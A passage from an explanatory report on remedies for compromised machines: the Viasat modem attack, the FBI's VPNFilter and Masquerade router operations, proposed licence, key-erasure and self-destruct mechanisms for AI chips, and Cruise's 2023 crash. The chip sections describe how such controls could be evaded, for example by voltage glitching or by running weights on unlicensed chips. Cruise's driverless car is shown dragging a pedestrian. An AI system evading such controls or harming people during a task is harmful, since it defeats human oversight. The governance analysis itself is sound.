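Viasat nevertheless relied heavily on replacement. By 30 March, almost five weeks after the attack, it had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems to its distributors. It had sent a repair over the air to some customers' modems, presumably because they could still connect. Where that did not restore service quickly enough, Viasat considered a new modem the most efficient remedy. Distributors may have kept some of the new modems in stock, but the agency put the number of affected devices at 27,000 or more, so replacement seems to have been the usual remedy.

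Viasat did not explain why resetting the modems would have been slower than shipping replacements, but the circumstances suggest a reason. The attack had cut the connection Viasat normally used to repair the modems, so somebody would have had to reset most of them by hand. Viasat also sold its service wholesale and did not usually deal with the customers, so only the distributors could tell which households needed help. A distributor could mail each of those households a working modem without teaching anyone to repair the old one.

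Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours and fully stabilised it within several days, but at the end of March it was still supplying modems to customers without service. It gave no end date for the recovery and no figure for the cost.

The attack also affected other companies. It interrupted the remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany operated by Enercon, and CCDCOE records that they remained offline for several weeks. The turbines may have kept generating electricity while offline, because a turbine can run under its own local controller. But without the link, staff in a distant control room cannot see a fault developing or stop the turbine.

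The attack on Viasat overwrote the modems' data and left their circuits intact, the reverse of what the surge device did to Angelopoulou and colleagues' four computers. Users needed a working replacement in both cases, but the modems were easier to investigate because they could still run. Investigators traced the failure to the overwritten memory and ruled out an electrical cause because the components were undamaged.

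Outsiders could also check part of the company's account. Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher in Spain, did his own forensic examination of one attacked modem. The magazine Aerospace America lists his work, Viasat's overview and a study by a Johns Hopkins University laboratory as the three main sources of knowledge about the attack. A factory reset would probably have replaced the overwritten data needed for such an examination. Mailing the customer a new modem leaves the old one as evidence, if somebody collects it before the customer throws it away.

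### VPNFilter: why the FBI asked for a reboot

Unlike the modems, the routers still worked, and most owners had no reason to suspect anything. In May 2018 Talos, the security research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, reported that malicious software it called VPNFilter had infected at least 500,000 routers and storage devices in at least 54 countries. The US government attributed the network of infected devices to a hacking group known as Sofacy or APT28, which researchers link to Russian military intelligence.

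The small first part of VPNFilter downloaded a larger second part, which could copy files and carry out the attackers' commands. Optional modules added functions such as stealing passwords. A reboot removed the second part and the modules, but the first part survived because it had added itself to the device's scheduled tasks. AI Investigations advises responders to look there, among other places, for what an AI agent has left behind.

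Some versions of the second part could also overwrite a router's built-in software, or firmware, and make the router unusable. Talos said most victims would have neither the tools nor the knowledge to repair it. Talos was highly confident that the attackers could do this to most of the devices they controlled, which might have cut off hundreds of thousands of people from the internet. Defenders therefore had to weigh the value of investigating further against the risk that the attackers would destroy the routers first.

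The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) asked every owner of a home or small-office router to switch it off and on again. The FBI's *Foreign Cyber Actors Target Home and Office Routers and Networked Devices Worldwide*, a public notice, gave two reasons: a reboot would disrupt the software temporarily and help to identify infected devices. The second reason depended on a trap that the FBI had already set. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Disrupt Advanced Persistent Threat 28 Botnet* and Shadowserver's *VPNFilter* (2018) describe how it worked:

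1. The first part normally found the second through accounts on Photobucket, a photo-sharing site. The authorities compelled the site to remove them.
2. When Photobucket failed, the first part turned to a backup internet domain. The FBI obtained a court order and redirected that domain to its own server.
3. An owner rebooted the router, which cleared the second part from it.
4. The first part contacted the backup domain for a new copy, but reached the FBI's server and could not download one.
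5. The server recorded the router's internet address. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation, passed the address to internet providers and national response teams that could help the owner.

The FBI had to take control of the domain before owners rebooted. Otherwise, the first part would soon have fetched a fresh copy from the attackers. The US Department of Justice expected the attackers to eventually discover the weakness in their system, so it urged owners to reboot as soon as possible.

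Much of the preparation depended on a single router. McKeown's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Seizure Warrant*, the FBI's sworn request to the court, describes how agents visited a router's owner in western Pennsylvania in August 2017. The owner voluntarily gave them the router and let them monitor the traffic leaving her home network. They saw the router trying to reach one of the Photobucket accounts. In March 2018 an outside expert told the FBI that samples of the software contacted the same account and, as a backup, the domain that the FBI later seized. This evidence enabled investigators to locate thousands of other routers without visiting them.

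### What a factory reset would have removed

A factory reset would have gone further than a reboot. Help Net Security's *VPNFilter malware compromises over 500,000 networking devices around the world* (2018) advised owners to reboot and then restore the factory settings, saying this should remove the first part of the malware as well. Talos also recommended a factory reset for all routers of these kinds, whether or not their owners suspected an infection, but said only that this would remove the later parts.

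After a factory reset, the owner has to set up the router again, including the network name, the password and any special settings. The reset also removes the part of the malware that would have contacted the FBI's server, so a router reset before it made contact would never appear in the records. The FBI's milder measure, a reboot, left that part in place, and its contact with the server gave investigators their evidence.

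Restoring a router to its factory state also does not protect it from a second infection. All the affected models that Talos identified had publicly known weaknesses, and a router restored to old firmware still has them. The owner must therefore install an update as well, if the manufacturer offers one.

US-CERT's *Cyber Actors Target Home and Office Routers and Networked Devices Worldwide*, an alert from the US government's computer emergency team, repeated the public advice to reboot but told network defenders to remove the first part of the malware and block its traffic before doing so. A company with its own technicians can find its routers without the FBI's help and gains little from leaving the first part in place. A household usually cannot remove that part but can reboot the router by unplugging it.

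The wording of the public advice could also have misled people. Shadowserver reported that the FBI was recommending a "hard reset", which many people take to mean a factory reset, although the effects it described were those of a reboot. An owner who did a factory reset might have erased the settings and the evidence. A company that asks thousands of customers to restart a robot would do well to say which button to press and for how long.

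### How many routers remained infected

Soon after the operation began, Shadowserver was seeing about 14,000 infected internet addresses a day, roughly half of them in Ukraine. The FBI's server recorded only devices that contacted it, and a router that nobody had rebooted might still have been running the second part without needing a new copy. The gap between Shadowserver's figure and Talos's estimate of 500,000 therefore does not show that owners had cleaned the other routers.

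Shadowserver later reported that the daily count peaked at 14,966 on 24 July 2018, two months after the appeal. It may have risen because the infection was spreading or because more routers had restarted and begun to contact the server, and the count alone does not show which.

*VPNFilter Two Years Later*, Trend Micro's analysis with Shadowserver, reports that 5,447 networks were still infected more than two years after the operation, about 39% of the initial 14,000. Trend Micro expected infections to persist for years, perhaps until people physically replaced the devices, and warned that a different attacker could take over the network. The seizure made the routers harder to control but did not put them out of the attackers' reach, because the malware's first part waited for a direct command from outside if neither Photobucket nor the backup domain answered.

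Trend Micro pointed out that many people rented their routers from internet providers and could not update the firmware without the provider's permission. Talos had asked providers to reboot customers' routers for them and to work with customers on updates. A warning from the FBI's server had to pass through Shadowserver and a provider or national response team before it reached a household, and any of them could fail to act on it.

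### Police commands to private routers in 2026

In the VPNFilter operation, the FBI took over a domain but left owners to deal with their own routers. It has since sent commands to private devices itself. On 7 April 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* announced one such operation, named Masquerade. Russian military intelligence had changed settings on thousands of TP-Link routers worldwide so that some requests for legitimate websites led to fraudulent copies, where it could collect passwords and emails.

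With a court's authorisation, the FBI sent the compromised routers in the United States commands that collected evidence of the intruders' activity, restored the correct source of website addresses and closed the route the intruders had used to get in. The government had first tested the commands extensively on the affected models. It said the commands did not disrupt the routers' normal functions or collect the content of users' communications.

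This reset was much narrower than restoring the factory state. The FBI corrected the settings the intruders had changed and left the rest of the owner's configuration alone. In the warehouse, operators could likewise correct one false entry in the shared map and keep the rest of the week's learning, but they would need to know which entry was wrong. Investigators knew what a correct router setting looked like, but nobody can yet pick out a faulty value in a set of model weights as easily.

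Owners could undo the FBI's changes at any time by pressing the router's reset button or changing its settings. The US Department of Justice presented this as a safeguard for owners, but it also meant that a factory reset, normally the more thorough remedy, could make the router vulnerable again. The department therefore asked owners to update their firmware and replace routers that manufacturers no longer supported. The FBI worked with internet providers to notify the owners.

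The owners lived in more than 23 states, but MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted that officials did not disclose how many routers the operation covered. Without that number or a later count of routers hacked again, outsiders cannot calculate how often the remedy worked.

Earlier operations had similar limits. In 2022 the FBI copied and removed malicious software called Cyclops Blink from the devices that controlled a network of thousands of infected machines. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* warned that victims still had to correct the weakness in their own devices. In another case, the FBI deleted malicious software from routers that Chinese state hackers had used and blocked the routers' contact with the controllers. The vast majority of these routers no longer received security updates, according to the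 department's *U.S. Government Disrupts Botnet People's Republic of China Used to Conceal Hacking*, so the weakness would remain until they were replaced.

The authorities still combine removing malware with seizing domains. In November 2026 they reported removing Gootloader from more than 100 servers and seizing related domain names. Gootloader is malicious software linked to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims (Phillips (2026), in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*).

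### Who acted, and by what authority

The people who could reach the devices fastest often had no right to access them, and the owners, who had the clearest right, often did not know about the problem or could not fix it.

| Who acted | What they did | Authority | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker on KA-SAT | Overwrote the modems' memory | None | The electronics survived |
| Viasat and its distributors | Sent updates and shipped new modems | Control of the network and contracts with customers | Many modems could not connect |
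| FBI, VPNFilter | Seized a domain and recorded addresses | Court order | The first part stayed on the routers |
| FBI, Masquerade | Collected evidence and corrected settings | Court authorisation | Covered only routers in the United States; owners could reverse it |
| Individual owners | Rebooted, reset, updated or replaced devices | Ownership | Many rented their routers and could not update them |

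The VPNFilter order treated the domain as property used in a crime, which American law allows a court to confiscate. The court addressed it to VeriSign, which keeps the register of all ".com" names, so one order affected infected devices around the world. McKeown told the court that the FBI's server would record where each message came from but not its content.

Searching the routers themselves requires a different kind of warrant. Rule 41(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure allows a judge in certain cases to authorise remote searches of devices inside or outside the judge's own district. The FBI applied under this rule for a warrant covering the routers that the Chinese state hackers had used (*Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*). In the VPNFilter case, the FBI relied on Shadowserver to pass the addresses of devices abroad to people who could act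 there.

These warrants concern criminal intrusions into other people's property, and powers over AI developers rest on other laws. A warehouse company that owns its robots needs no warrant to reset them. Authority is less clear when a manufacturer wants to erase the learned state of robots it has already sold, or when the police want to erase it and the manufacturer refuses.

### Which costs depend on physical access

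Most of the work in a remote repair comes at the beginning. Engineers must write the commands and test them on every affected model, as the government did before Operation Masquerade, but sending them to 10,000 routers takes little more work than sending them to ten. When someone has to work on each machine in person, the labour grows with the number of machines, and so does the travel if they are in different places.

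Suppose a manual reset takes 15 minutes. Resetting the 1,000 robots in the hypothetical warehouse would take 250 hours, or just over three days for ten technicians working eight hours a day. Resetting 30,000 modems in separate homes, with an hour's travel to each, would take 37,500 hours, or 47 working days for a hundred technicians. If customers receive new modems by post and plug them in themselves, thousands can do so on the same day.

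Replacement can then cost less than a reset, even though the old hardware is sound. Suppose a new modem costs $100 including postage, and a technician's visit costs $150. Replacing 30,000 modems would cost $3 million, while resetting them by hand would cost $4.5 million, before counting the extra weeks without service. In the break-even rule, *R* would exceed the cost of replacement. A surge still wouldn't be worthwhile, because a workshop can reset the old modems for other customers. For a $30,000 robot, a technician's visit would cost far less than replacement.

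Collecting evidence can also require physical access. The FBI's server could record a router's address remotely, but investigators obtained the first router from its owner, and Santamarta needed an attacked modem. A company that replaces machines by post should therefore include a return label and ask for at least a sample of the old ones back.

If operators isolate a machine in a customer's home by cutting every connection to it, they can no longer repair it remotely by sending an older version of its software. Unless they keep a separate, protected channel open for the repair, they must pay for a visit or a parcel for each machine.

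## Chips designed to disable or destroy themselves

A machine that has lost every connection cannot receive an order to shut down. Some designers of AI chips therefore propose a chip that would run only while it kept receiving permission, and would stop when nobody renewed it. Others propose chips that erase their own secret keys, or burn themselves out, when someone tampers with them. These proposals are for the large processors that train and run AI models in data centres, and most have not been built.

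| | Operating licence | Zeroization (erasing the secret keys a device needs) | Permanent damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Nobody renews the licence | Sensors detect tampering | The same sensors, if the chip has this option |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, with a new licence | Only by installing new keys | No |
| Model weights | Intact in storage | Copies inside the enclosure erased or unreadable; others intact | The chip cannot run them, but stored copies may survive |
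| Logs | Intact in storage | Lost if kept only inside the enclosure | May survive on undamaged storage |

### Operating licences

The licence idea goes back to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It proposed a security module, a small protected circuit, on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the chip's software was up to date and that its licence, a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, had not expired. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from working.

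CNAS was more concerned with smuggling than with rogue AI. If a buyer turned out to have acquired chips in breach of export rules, the issuer would not renew the licence. Much of the technology already existed. Similar mechanisms keep unauthorised apps off iPhones and let Google check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But commercial versions are not usually built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden them.

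In an early demonstration in November 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security showed how the security module of an ordinary Intel processor could restrict unauthorised use of an AI model (Fist, 2024).

A single checking circuit is a weak point. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, described an attack in which someone disturbs the voltage at the exact moment when a chip checks a signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. A newer design, which Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, published that September, would spread thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block works independently:

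1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the part of the chip that it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the issuer of licences.
3. The issuer uses a private key to sign a licence valid only for that number, so nobody can use an old licence again.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
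5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, that part of the chip stops.

The blocks would control simple but essential functions, such as adding numbers or routing data. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 AI chip. No working chip yet uses the design.

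The issuer would stop a misbehaving model by withholding the next licence and waiting for the allowance to run out, which is far too slow for a fault that spreads within minutes. Petrie suggested that licences last for days, so that a network failure would not stop legitimate users. If a licence covered three days of normal use and the fault appeared just after a renewal, the model could run for almost three more days, or longer if it used the chip sparingly, because the allowance counts operations, not hours.

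Operators who can reach the building could shorten the wait by switching off the power, which would reset the allowance to zero. The chips would then not work again until the issuer approved, whereas anyone with access to the switch can reverse an ordinary power cut.

A lapsed licence does not erase the stored weights or logs, and investigators may be able to copy the chip's volatile memory if nobody has cut the power. But anyone with a copy of the weights could load them onto chips that need no licence. Petrie and Aarne estimated that new safeguards built into AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in the most advanced AI development after a manufacturer started work. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, which described the CNAS licence as the "proposed ultimate kill switch", noted that strong AI systems run across many computers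 and cannot be shut off at a single point. A licence would stop such a system only if most of those computers needed one.

### Erasing the keys when someone tampers with the chip

Tamper response is an automatic reaction to a physical attack, in which an owner or thief opens the hardware to get round its restrictions or steal its secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed placing each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors the chip and can block it. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned the work. The design is meant to let rival states verify each other's promises, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model, without seeing each other's technical secrets.

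Petrie and Aarne listed several ways to detect a breach. A thin conductor can zigzag through the enclosure's walls, so that drilling through it changes its electrical properties. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage disturbances or rapid temperature changes. A battery keeps the sensors working if an attacker cuts the power. When the sensors detect tampering, the system wipes the secret information inside, including the key the chip uses to sign claims about its own use.

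Petrie and colleagues kept the sensors and the wiping mechanism separate from the second processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely. This protects owners from sabotage, but it also means that tamper response cannot stop a misbehaving AI, because it would not set off the sensors while the enclosure was intact. The second processor would have to stop it, for example by blocking the chip whenever the owner failed to install an approved update, which might be required every three months. This would work like a licence, but the wait before the chip stopped would be even longer.

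In this design, the standard response is to erase the secrets, and destroying the chip is optional. Erasure is enough for confidentiality or verification, because a thief gets no readable weights and a chip without its signing key can no longer produce convincing false claims. Destruction alone would protect the secrets less well; investigators recovered all the data from the van's burnt-out memory chip. A designer who wants to protect weights must therefore erase them, or the keys that decrypt them, even if the chip is also destroyed.

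Other papers do not specify whether a chip should be disabled or destroyed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes responses ranging from zeroization (erasing sensitive data) to permanent self-destruction. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives deleting model weights and keys as one example of a response.

Erasure works less well against an owner who wants the computing power and does not care about the secrets. Designers could encrypt the software a chip needs to operate, so that losing the key would disable the chip. But Petrie and Aarne pointed out that an attacker would need to obtain that software only once, perhaps from one disloyal employee of the manufacturer, to unlock every chip. They concluded that tampering should disable the chips permanently if a state might openly break a treaty and keep using them.

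Nobody can recover the erased keys from the chip itself. A manufacturer might be able to install new ones, but Petrie and Aarne wanted to prevent anyone from reusing a chip that an attacker might have altered. They suggested that every chip frequently send a signal that all is well, and that inspectors investigate any chip that stops sending it. Operators would also need to copy logs out of the enclosure regularly, because otherwise someone could destroy the evidence of an incident by drilling into the case.

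### Burning out the chip

Petrie and Aarne described three ways to destroy a chip after tampering:

- Capacitors, which store electric charge, release it into critical parts of the chip. This is a destructive surge. It requires no change to the main chip, so manufacturers could add it to existing designs.
- Thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, put the chip into a state in which it cannot work. Engineers must design them into the chip from the beginning.
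- Nanothermite, a material that burns with intense heat, destroys components on the chip's surface. Petrie and Aarne called this option more experimental.

Tamper-responsive enclosures already exist for small processors that handle secret keys. IBM and Private Machines sell four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard. Nobody has publicly broken them, although someone broke an older IBM model. AI chips are harder to enclose because one chip can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and an attacker could get in through any opening for air or coolant. Petrie and Aarne thought that a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

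An informal post online suggested attaching long cables to AI processors so that a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would destroy them more readily. It drew on Vermeer's remark that long wires collect more energy from such a pulse. The writer wondered whether this might be a cheaper and simpler short-term measure than building in a shutdown mechanism, but offered no design and reported no test.

Such a cable would also collect energy from nearby lightning and electrical faults. If the voltage rises in proportion to length, a one-metre cable would pick up the same 500 volts as Vermeer's one-centimetre antenna in a field a hundred times weaker. The owner would have to accept more accidental losses or fit a surge protector, which diverts excess voltage away from the equipment. The protector would have to be slow enough to let through the first, very fast part of the pulse, but it might still stop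 lightning surges. This design might work in principle, but it would still require a nuclear explosion, and anyone with access to the machine could cut the cable off.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a network has 100,000 chips that cost $30,000 each, and 0.1% of them falsely detect tampering each year. If those chips destroy themselves, the owner loses 100 chips, or $3 million, a year. A false alarm that triggered every chip in the network would destroy $3 billion worth of chips, equal to the losses from a thousand years of individual false alarms.

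With a reversible lock, the owner loses only the use of the chips. The table assumes that an idle chip costs $2 an hour in lost work, that a false lock lasts a day, and that replacing erased keys costs $1,000 a chip. These three figures are also invented.

| Response | 100 false triggers a year | One false trigger across the network |
|---|---|---|
| Lock for one day | $4,800 | $4.8 million |
| Erase the keys | $100,000 | $100 million |
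| Destroy the chip | $3 million | $3 billion |

On these assumptions, a lock would have to keep the whole network idle for 625 days to cost as much as destroying it. The table does not include the work the owner of destroyed chips would also lose while waiting for replacements.

The yearly rate for single chips does not show how likely a network-wide trigger is. If the response cannot be triggered remotely, no one can mistakenly send the command to the whole network, but thousands of chips could still react to the same event. If the sensors responded to rapid heating, for example, a cooling failure could set off every enclosure in a building. Even a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing the whole network would double the expected loss, from $3 million to $6 million.

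Repairs are another likely source of false alarms. If technicians must open an enclosure to replace a part, the sensors may register the repair as an attack. Petrie and Aarne noted that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 chips stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. A false alarm in an enclosure holding a full rack of 72 chips would destroy $2.16 million worth of hardware. Petrie and Aarne, whose design goals include keeping false alarms rare, suggested including spare chips so that an enclosure could stay shut after a few failures.

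A lock is reversible only while somebody can issue licences. Petrie warned that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop permanently. In the example, the owner would again lose $3 billion, even though the chips were undamaged. Petrie therefore recommended keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places. A thief who copied the keys could issue unlimited licences, so Petrie also proposed different keys for different batches of chips.

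### Who would hold the keys

CNAS would have the manufacturer or a regulator renew licences. Petrie and colleagues considered a wider range of licensors, from the chip's owner alone to a group of states that would have to agree. If three of five states must sign each licence, any three can stop the chips by refusing, but no single state can. If all five must sign, any one of them can shut down everybody's chips.

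Supporters mainly want control over chips after their sale. CNAS argued that the United States could then replace sweeping export bans with narrower rules, because it could act against buyers who broke them. CNAS also argued that the government could install the mechanism now and decide later whether to use it. Petrie added that if a laboratory discovered that a common way of developing AI produces dangerous systems that seek power, regulators could stop chips even in places they could not inspect.

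Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, objects to built-in shutdown functions. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of that bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes the company's position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It also quotes Nvidia's view that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". On that view, whether a function is a backdoor depends on who controls it, and a licence that a regulator could withhold from the user would count as one.

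The designers of tamper response share part of this concern. Petrie and Aarne warned that a state involved in designing or making the chips might hide a sabotage function in them that a signal or timer would later activate. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, raised a similar fear in July 2025, when it summoned the American company Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote-shutdown functions in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

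Petrie and colleagues recommended an openly published design, which would let buyers look for hidden functions. But it would not satisfy a government that objects to the licence itself. If Washington issued the licence, a Chinese data centre would stop whenever Washington declined to renew it.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, deals with smuggling and would not create an off-switch. It is separate from the AI Kill Switch Act. The text that Huizenga (2026) proposed in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern.

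The mechanism could be electronic, such as location checks by signal, but it could also be periodic inspections or a trusted company's confirmation that it still has all its chips. Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objected in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections would give owners time to move incriminating hardware before the inspectors arrived.

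In a location check, a chip exchanges signals with a computer at a known place, and the travel time shows roughly how far apart they are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the accuracy at about 50 miles and says that working prototypes exist on Nvidia H100 chips. A chip that failed the check would keep running. Even a perfect location-check system would therefore not stop a misbehaving AI, though authorities could use it to find which building to disconnect.

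The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also says that the bill forbids kill switches, but the June text is weaker. Under that text, nothing in the section may be construed to direct the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch. On a plain reading, the clause neither requires the Secretary to demand a kill switch nor bans one. The text also requires the Secretary to assess stronger mechanisms within two years, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and allows the Secretary to require them later. An earlier version went further and would have required the government to assess mechanisms that reduce a chip's performance or switch it off, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

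The industry's objections concerned feasibility as well as security. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on what he said. On 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' location for government audits.

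Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by early December 2026. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach it, with minimal changes, to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. Under the June text, the Act's requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States.

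## Stopping a fleet of driverless cars: Cruise in 2023

In October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) stopped a fleet of driverless cars without using a built-in off-switch. It suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company about 79% owned by General Motors (GM), after a Cruise car dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. Cruise then halted its driverless cars across the country and corrected their software. Unlike the modems and routers, these machines ran on AI and could injure people while coming to a halt.

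Much of the detail comes from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators, and the published version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) used the two reports to make his own reconstruction of the events, and advised readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

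### Why the car moved after it had stopped

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, the Cruise car, which had nobody inside, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman walked into the crosswalk against the pedestrian signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

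| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk; the Cruise car is travelling at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves its lane; the car has reached about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The car's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
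| +1.78 | The car stops |
| +1.83 | It starts moving again |
| +5.8 | A wheel-sensor mismatch triggers another stop |
| +8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

The car kept accelerating while the woman was still in front of it because its prediction model predicted that she would be out of its lane in time. The model also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for the possibility that they would collide. After the Nissan hit her, the software recognised her only intermittently. The car braked because an object it could not identify was in the road ahead.

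Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman used a calculation from the same analysis to argue that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Exponent and Koopman agree about what went wrong next.

The collision software used the last available tracking data to work out where the impact had occurred. The car's body hid most of the woman from its lidar, the laser scanners that measure distance. Only her raised leg was in view, bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but after this supposed side impact it was to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so after standing still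 for a twentieth of a second it set off to find another place to stop.

The software lacked her position when it made this decision. Recognising her as a pedestrian would not have changed the decision, because the software already treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian when choosing a response. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so a routine check for broken parts would probably have passed the car as fit to drive.

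The car dragged her at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's movement, so the wheels turned by different amounts. The software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and stopped the car, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote operators in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argued that the car should have waited for them before moving.

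### How Cruise found out

Three minutes after the crash, the car sent the operators a 14-second video that showed the collision but ended before the dragging. Police then agreed not to impound the car, which held the full recording, and let Cruise take it away in exchange for a copy of this clip.

Cruise began copying the car's data at 1:30 a.m. The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14, but staff were not notified until 6:28, when the rest of the data had finished uploading. Meanwhile Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, examined the trajectory data the car had sent to Arizona. At 3:45 he told colleagues that the car seemed to have moved one or two car lengths with the woman underneath. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood, and those pictures were in a company database by 2:23.

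If a surge had burnt out the car's electronics as it came to rest, Cruise could not have downloaded the full video in the usual way. The storage might have survived, as it did in the four computers that Angelopoulou and colleagues tested, but recovering the video would have taken longer. The trajectory data and the photographs would still have shown that the car had moved. Explaining why it moved required detailed logs from the car itself, which showed that the software had recorded a side impact.

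### What the regulators saw

More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. The company planned to play the full video and answer questions, assuming the video would need no explanation. Wood presented it from his home computer, over an unreliable internet connection.

| Officials briefed on 3 October | What happened with the video | Did anyone discuss the dragging? |
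|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Played twice, with connection problems | No |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator | Kept freezing; Wood paused it at the impact and did not resume | No, but NHTSA received a copy within hours |
| DMV and California Highway Patrol | Disputed | No |
| CPUC, by telephone | Disputed whether Cruise offered to show it | No |
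| City transport, police and fire officials | Played in full, as many as six times | Yes |

The last meeting was with city officials, and the connection held. After watching the car stop and start again, one official asked whether it was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise confirmed that it was. This is good evidence that the recording was clear enough and that the earlier meetings failed because officials did not see all of it or nobody told them what to look for.

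Cruise's staff had expected the question. Before the NHTSA meeting, the deputy general counsel called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes. NHTSA had also asked in advance whether the car or its remote operator could tell that a pedestrian was trapped. Yet nobody from Cruise brought up the movement, and the company's first two written reports to NHTSA didn't mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

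The DMV and Cruise disagree about what the DMV saw. California DMV (2023) said in its suspension order that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV learned of the later movement from another government agency. One Cruise employee at the meeting agreed with the DMV, but the others said Wood had shown the full video. A forensic examination of Wood's computer could not settle the question. Quinn Emanuel thought Wood had probably played or tried to play the full version, but that the connection had quite likely kept the regulators from seeing the end.

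On 10 October the DMV demanded footage from nine cameras, starting 60 seconds before the impact. Three days later Cruise showed it a nine-minute compilation from six cameras that left out the low front views, which showed the impact and the later movement most clearly. DMV officials insisted on the 45-second version, and Cruise uploaded it that day. The CPUC did not receive a copy until 19 October.

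Cruise showed journalists even less, a clip that stopped just before its own car hit the woman. It also told them that the car had come to "a complete stop" immediately after the impact, and kept saying so after its leaders knew this was wrong. Executives were preoccupied with early reports that blamed Cruise without mentioning the Nissan. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had meant to deceive the regulators, and blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgement. But two people it interviewed described an employee's relief that the DMV had not noticed the dragging, and one recalled the words "we dodged a bullet".

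The law may require a company to keep its recordings, but here regulators went without them for days even though they were intact. After a fleet accident, an investigator would need a direct copy of the car's data, including every camera view, and a written account of each movement. Police at the scene could have improved their position by keeping the car until someone had copied its data in front of them.

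### From one car to the whole fleet

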